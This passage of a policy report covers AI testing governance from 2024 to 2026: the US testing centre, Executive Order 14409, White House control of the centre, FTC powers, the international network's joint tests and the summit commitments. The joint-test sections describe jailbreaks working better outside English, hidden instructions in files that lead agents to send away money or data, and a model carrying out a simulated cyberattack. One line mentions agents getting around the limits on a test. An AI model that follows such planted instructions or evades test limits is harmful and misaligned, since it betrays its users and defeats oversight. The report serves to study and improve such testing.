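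The AI developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data. He is right that weak safeguards are different from a hidden means of spying, but the centre's main findings were about weak safeguards. Anyone with the necessary computers can test those findings by downloading the DeepSeek models and trying similar attacks.

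His complaint about the framing is stronger. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick introduced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The cost finding also appeared under a heading about "comparable U.S. models", though it was based on only one. A reader can accept the measurements without accepting Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

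The results are also dated. In May 2026, NIST released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 97% on one mathematics test, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a widely used public test of software engineering, it scored 74% against GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, a software test that the centre built and kept private, it scored 44% against 78%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because developers can prepare a model for a public test, which is a good argument for a government body writing its own.

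Agreements with US companies help the centre even when it tests Chinese models. In July 2026, it and the UK institute assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The agreements let them compare it with US models running without their safeguards. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, but the testers concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected business systems on its own once given access.

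### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Trump nearly gave the government much stronger powers over US models. A draft order proposed a compulsory 90-day review before release, but he cancelled the signing on 21 May 2026 because he feared it would weaken America's lead, The Next Web reported. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that works roughly like this:

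1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
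4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer one week and still follow the order. The period ends the day trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models.

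The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They consult NIST, but the order does not mention the centre by name. The classified tests also do not cover biological or chemical weapons. The centre can still test for these under its own agreements, but the new process gives developers no extra reason to wait for the results.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework, but gave no details. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day but had no plans to publish it. CBS News found it still unpublished on 10 September. The public therefore had the order's outline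 but not the terms offered to companies, the threshold for a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners.

There is a case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train models to do well on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret too is less clear. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that people familiar with the August discussions said the government would review only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. If so, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

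The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing criteria would cause no delay, but extra reviewers would need time, which is scarce in a window of 30 days or less.

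Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) questioned how voluntary the process would be in practice, since officials could use the review to extract concessions. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, the first request of its kind according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CNBC later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

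The testing centre cannot stop a company from offering a model, but the administration has done so at least once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

### The request to test before Britain

On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

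A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, explaining, "Because they're American companies". This concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need time to fix them. But the UK institute had been testing US models before release since 2024, looking for the same dangers.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It announced that only some US organisations had access and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. It declined to comment to Politico. It is less clear what OpenAI did, because it declined to comment to Bloomberg.

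The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House had interrupted another country's testing with a request that, as far as is publicly known, had no legal force. Companies that need the government's goodwill for contracts, approvals and export decisions have good reason to treat such a request as an instruction.

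### Who runs the centre, and what it still publishes

The centre has also come under closer White House control. In October 2026 The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move.

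*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre still receives only $10 million a year, its initial budget.

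The centre also lacked a permanent head. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job as well as his own. A testing body depends on companies trusting it with their most valuable product, and that trust must be harder to earn when its leaders keep changing and other staff are leaving.

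The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The first public sign was a Wall Street Journal report on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. He asked them to let it continue publishing where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers.

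The halt was only partial. NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July (NIST, 2026), and the Kimi K3 results came out six days later. The centre's list of NIST publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which appeared in August. In November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

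But all three assessments were of Chinese models. The list appears to contain no report devoted to a US company's model since the joint tests with Britain in 2024, although later reports use US models for comparison. The public can therefore learn a good deal from the centre about the weaknesses of DeepSeek or Kimi, but very little about those of the newest versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks and would ensure continued US leadership. The statement does not explain why publication stopped or who can now overrule the centre's scientists.

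The government's position on reporting incidents is also unclear. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A week later the centre, the NSA and CISA published guidance on AI agents that take significant actions without instructions, such as getting around the limits on a test. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) includes notifying the government among its ten voluntary practices.

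### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony from companies without their consent. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (2026).

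The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which is much older than generative AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For example, a company might advertise a chatbot as safe for teenagers after finding in its own tests that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

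To investigate, the FTC can require a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and send people to testify under oath. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to, and the company risks being held in contempt if it disobeys the order.

Suppose a developer's filter against voice cloning fails for a week and fraudsters use the model to clone voices. The centre could ask what happened, but the developer could decline to answer. The incident guidance wouldn't help, because it covers agents acting without instructions, not people misusing a model. But the FTC could demand the engineers' messages and complaint records, and ask executives under oath when they learned of the failure.

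These powers are better suited to investigating a company's past conduct than to assessing what its next model can do. The FTC does not approve models before release, and its investigations often take much longer than the 30 days in the August framework. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Instead, it usually seeks an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can pursue fines if the company breaks that order.

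Consumer law gives some legal weight to companies' voluntary promises. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger but does not, the FTC may be able to treat the statement as deceptive. Promising less reduces this risk, but the developer could still face a claim that its product was unfair.

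## What do the other national institutes and their network add?

The institutes outside Britain and the United States add more languages, more testers and a second opinion on testing methods. They and the UK and US bodies form a ten-member network that has run three joint tests and published guidance on how to evaluate AI models. The network has no power over companies or its own members.

### How other governments built their institutes

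Most governments placed their institute inside an existing organisation. This was quick and cheap, but as a result few institutes have their own legal identity or protected budget.

| Country | Host | Legal basis | Main work | Does it test models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency | Government decision, 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red teaming | Yes, mainly in joint exercises |
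| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which is state-funded | Government decision, 2024; the AI Basic Act now provides for it | Research and evaluation | Yes |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Testing methods and tools | Yes, and it leads joint exercises |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Government programme, 2024 | Funding and carrying out research | Yes, in joint exercises |
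| France | Several public bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, 2025; no separate legal entity | Coordinating public evaluation work | Yes, through those bodies |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision, 2025 | Advice to government, shared guidance | Outside researchers did its joint testing in 2025 |
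| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Government decision, 2025 | Research projects at universities | Mostly gathers tools and methods from partners |
| China | An association of universities and research institutes | No statute of its own | Representing Chinese researchers abroad | Its member institutes do |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute in 2025 | None | Language expertise and test tasks | Yes, in joint exercises |

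South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis, but the AI Basic Act gives the science ministry, not the institute, the power to investigate companies. None of the bodies in the table can order a developer to hand over a model.

Canada divides the work among several organizations. The ministry leads the institute, the National Research Council does some of the research, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds outside experts (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The institute has an agreement with Cohere, Canada's best-known model developer, and signed a $1 million partnership with the UK institute in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend (Government of Canada, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). The government is now spending $50 million to expand the institute (Innovation,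 Science and Economic Development Canada, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*).

A country can contribute without a large institute. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, and concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the African states with data. Yet Kenyan researchers checked replies in Kiswahili and wrote ten fraud tasks for a joint test, including some about M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, that a tester in London or San Francisco would be unlikely to think of.

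India and China do not belong to the network. China's absence is more awkward because members have to test Chinese models without help from the institutes that know them best.

### A network without a treaty

Governments announced the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU participates through its AI Office, which, unlike most of the other institutes, has legal powers over developers.

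The network is not based on a treaty, and members face no penalty for ignoring what they agreed. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members adopted a mission statement that describes the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise", and agreed to work together on research, testing, interpreting results and including more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative, reproducible and open to many kinds of participant.

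The United States was the network's first chair. Britain became "Network Coordinator" in December 2025, a title that gives it no authority over the other members. Its main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into written guidance.

At the launch, governments and charities also committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, including ways to label it and to stop models from producing sexual images of children or helping with impersonation. This was the network's most direct response to harms people were already suffering. South Korea pledged the most, $1.8 million a year for four years. Another $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the US aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year. Australia and Canada later led work on a research agenda on the subject, which the network published in July 2025.

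### Three joint tests

The joint exercises are the network's most substantial work. They were meant to improve testing methods, so the reasons the scores differed matter more than the scores themselves.

| Results published | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School maths, reading and general knowledge |
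| February 2025, with a full report that June | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Refusing harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Four unnamed models | 9, in one of two parts | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

For the first exercise, the three institutes chose a Meta model that anyone could download and benchmarks on which leading models already scored highly, because they wanted to compare testers. On the maths problems, Singapore initially reported 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams then exchanged code and logs, and found that their software set different limits on reply length and extracted final answers differently. If a length limit cuts off a reply before the final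 answer, the model gets no credit even if its reasoning is correct. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The reading test, which includes questions that can't be answered from the text, produced a wider gap that corrections could not remove. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The US testers had asked it to reason step by step and spent more time refining their instructions. The three teams had measured the same model with different amounts of help, so none of the scores was wrong. For dangerous abilities, the higher score is usually more relevant, as it was in the biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

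The second exercise examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin or Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran all the prompts on two models, and people at the participating institutes judged the replies. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The testers did not publish which model was which, so customers cannot use the scores to choose between them.

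Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. Jailbreaks worked best, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable reply to only about half of them. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

The exercise also tested how well a second model can grade replies, a method the US institute had used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The grading model's judgments differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in four other languages. It often wrongly accepted replies that began with a warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model advised consulting a professional but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The grading model accepted this reply, but the human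 reviewer rejected it because it helped the user.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that a prompt meant to elicit a breach of copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test in Canada because the copyright had expired there. A model that refused to reproduce the poem in Canada would have been overcautious.

The third exercise moved on to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on two separate sets of tests. In the tests that Singapore led, agents used simulated tools to carry out three kinds of task:

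- The user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send away money or private data.
- Nobody meant any harm, but the task was risky. For example, a user asked the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%. The failures include incompetence as well as dangerous actions, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended because the agent could not carry them out.

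A model could also look safe because it lacked skill in a language. The smaller model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by eight percentage points. Canada's reviewers suspected that it was less able to follow an attacker's instructions in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in the language as they got better at it. Such tests are therefore worth repeating with each new model.

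Grading was harder as well. The two grading models gave different verdicts from people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. They classified one request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

In the UK-led tests, British, EU and Australian testers gave two open-weight models 40 hard hacking challenges and 79 easier ones, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. Most made little difference; doubling the text a model could use on a task, for example, produced almost no extra successes. Repeating the attempts mattered much more. On the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49% of the challenges, and the other did so in 57%. A tester who tried each challenge only once could have reported the opposite result for many of them. The models also ran into faults in the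 test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do.

Seah and colleagues made a mistake too. Their results show that one model did worse when testers made its output more random, but their summary attributes this to the other model, so anyone who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong one.

Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have since continued this work without the others. In June 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published their joint test of whether agents leak data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them.

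### Did the United States withdraw from joint testing?

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating role is now "increasingly nominal". The network's records support only part of this.

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the reports on the second and third do not name it among the participants. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and its page on the third exercise, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), match those reports, as does the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. However, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* mentions working with "9 other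 members", and the Japan AI Safety Institute refers to ten countries. Either count would have to include the United States, because the network has only ten members. The lists of participants are better evidence, since these counts are passing remarks and may refer to the whole membership.

The United States stayed out of two exercises but did not leave the network. It sent a representative to the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, and was still a member when the network changed its name that December. In 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced the network's first consensus text. Its announcement, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, credited the US centre with founding the network. Even in the third exercise, the harder hacking challenges ran on code written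 by the US centre. In July 2026 the US and UK bodies jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The United States has not joined a published network-wide test since 2024, but it remains a member and still tests models with Britain. The other members could not make it take part in the network's tests. The reason for its absence is unclear. The change of government may have contributed, since the results of the second exercise were reported in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office.

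### A new name and an agreed method

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The new name describes what the network mostly does, but it also suggests a smaller ambition, since members had planned at the launch to work on reducing risks as well as measuring them.

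In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. These fit together roughly as follows.

| Subject | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what a test is for before designing it | Whether every test needs a theory of how the ability would cause harm |
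| Openness | Explain methods so that others can repeat the test | Which details to keep private |
| Reports | Describe each test separately and put the main findings in plain language | How flexible a standard report template should be |
| Settings | Choose them to measure either a model's best performance or its ordinary use | What to measure first when time and money are short |
| Reliability | Check for errors, state the uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures | How to test a whole AI product and not just the model inside it |

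Several of the eight agreed points follow directly from the joint tests. The advice on settings, for instance, addresses the problem that gave the same model three different reading scores. But the members agreed only on how to measure a model, not on how dangerous a result must be before a developer should delay a release, or who should decide.

The network's first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance builds on a NIST draft and is meant to help independent evaluators choose benchmarks, set up fair tests, keep records and find bugs. A company that buys tests from two firms should find the results easier to compare if both follow the guidance.

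But the guidance in the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out agents, red teaming, expert assessments, uplift studies and how to interpret results. The UK institute relies on several of these methods to judge whether a model could help a criminal, so the members have started with the part where agreement was easiest. They plan to cover agents next.

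Individual members have also published answers to the open questions. France's institute recommends first identifying which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running a quick test before a thorough one. Singapore's institute has written about building realistic tests for whole products.

### What can institutes safely tell one another?

A tester who discovers how to make a model explain the production of a nerve agent has learned something its developer urgently needs to know and a terrorist would like to know. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) starts from openness. It recommends that evaluators publish a test's purpose, method, settings, margin of error and any conflict of interest, and hold back three things:

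- test questions that contain dangerous information
- techniques for getting past safeguards
- enough of the test questions to stop developers from training models on them

How much to disclose depends on the audience. The public might learn that testers had broken a safeguard, while the developer would also learn how they did it. The Canadian institute puts the network's members in a trusted group that could receive jailbreak methods through secure channels.

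Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is more cautious. She sorts information by whether it might belong to a company and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable models.

| Share with the network | Examples |
|---|---|
| By default | Standards for testing, software such as Inspect, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
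| Case by case | Detailed test methods, forecasts of risk, results from pre-release tests once the model is out |
| Not by default | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

The two proposals differ partly because they deal with different dangers. The Canadian institute is mainly worried about misuse and spoiled tests, and its list of things to withhold doesn't mention trade secrets, which are central for Thurnherr. The UK and US institutes see unreleased models because companies trust them, and a company might stop cooperating if it found its results circulating among ten governments. Sharing results more widely also makes a leak to a rival country more likely.

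Under Thurnherr's cautious approach, if British testers found that an unreleased model wrote unusually convincing scam messages in Kiswahili, Kenya would not normally hear about it from the network until after the launch, and perhaps not even then. She recognises that sharing saves institutes from repeating one another's work, and that common standards give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones. She also points out that the case for sharing would be stronger if institutes could compel disclosure, because they would depend less on companies' goodwill.

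*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if the developer can keep its model private and the tester can keep its questions private. Existing arrangements protect the tester particularly poorly. If an institute runs its private test on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the questions and prepare its next model for them. Sharing the questions with nine other members would create nine more places where they could leak.

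In practice, governments are making separate arrangements for sensitive material. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that on 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership covering coordinated evaluations and information on frontier AI risks. The UK institute also has an agreement with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Thurnherr's scheme allows for this, since two close allies can share material that can't be shared among ten members. But members without such agreements, which may include those with the fewest testers, have to rely on what the others choose to publish.

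Nor do the institutes always control what they can share, as the White House's interruption of British testing in September 2026 showed.

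## What did the AI summits produce, and were the companies' pledges kept?

The four AI summits from 2023 to 2026 produced non-binding declarations, a regular scientific report and one set of company promises precise enough to check. At Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set limits. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to stop unilaterally.

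### Bletchley and Seoul

The United States and China both signed a warning about AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The governments wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study these risks together and to develop domestic policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances". Their only deadline was to meet again in 2024, so a government could keep its word by doing very little, which helps explain why so many signed.

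A smaller group, including ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but not China, went further on testing by backing a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

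The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text at Seoul, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK policy, reports that China did not sign it but did not rule out taking part in later summits. The leaders called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, and for more cooperation between the new national institutes.

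The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, said they would try to agree on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives the examples of a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that can evade human oversight. The ministers did not reach agreement in time, so the only thresholds were the ones that companies wrote for themselves. The British committee of MPs later included the lack of an official threshold among the ten gaps it found in the UK's own rules.

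### Paris and New Delhi

France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. People from more than 100 countries took part, and 58 countries signed the closing statement on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The signatories wanted wider access to AI, a market less concentrated in a few companies, and AI that is sustainable for people and the planet. Safety was now one of seven listed qualities, between "ethical" and "secure". The statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). One of its more concrete results was an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track how much energy AI uses.

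China signed the Paris statement, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had founded the summit series fifteen months earlier. The US government gave no immediate reason. Reuters reported that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said discussions were continuing, Britain was joining other initiatives, and it would sign only what was in its national interest. The British government also objected that the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or adequately address national security.

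Both countries signed the closing declaration at New Delhi in February 2026. On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala later brought the total to 91, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). China and every member of the G7 signed.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) was an easy text to sign. The version on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". Most of it is about access to computing, skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth. The passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The United States signed, but Nolan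 (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight in his speech and urged other countries to build on American technology.

In New Delhi, companies also made new voluntary promises to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI systems and to test those systems more in underrepresented languages and cultures. Such testing matters for safety as well as access, since joint tests by national institutes had found that safeguards are usually somewhat weaker outside English. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up constantly in the corridors but did not appear in the official outcome.

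Some policymakers told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris, and that New Delhi often felt like a trade fair. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Most of the governments in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate and have good reason to worry about being shut out of the technology, so the shift was not simply a retreat. But it did mean that governments at the later summits didn't ask the companies how they had carried out their earlier promises, at least in the texts they signed.

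Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

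### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government added the last of these names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

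Each company promised to publish a safety framework by that summit. According to the text, which AGORA, a library of AI policy documents, reproduces, the company would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and explain how it chose them
3. describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds
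4. say what it would do if a model reached a threshold

The fourth point contains the strongest promise, which is that "in the extreme" companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to help a novice make a biological weapon. It tests a new model, finds that the model could do this, adds filters and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work well enough, but has promised to stop if nothing it tries is enough.

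In this example the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Governments and other "trusted actors" were supposed to have a say in the thresholds, but only "as appropriate". Companies could keep details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They could change their approach as long as they published their reasons. No government or summit body was assigned to check any of this.

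The commitments mainly covered severe risks. The same companies also agreed to develop ways for people to tell whether audio or images are AI-generated, which matters more to the victim of a cloned voice. But they set no deadline, so it is much harder to say whether they kept this promise.

### Who published a framework, and what was in it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments drew on them. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline and published its final version in August 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that tracked the signatories, concluded that they had fallen short, though it credited several with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025)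 found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from mainland China, still had no published framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline.

The most detailed study of the other 12 is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

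The table shows their scores alongside the grades for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers fewer signatories but is more recent.

| Signatory | Framework published by late 2025? | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
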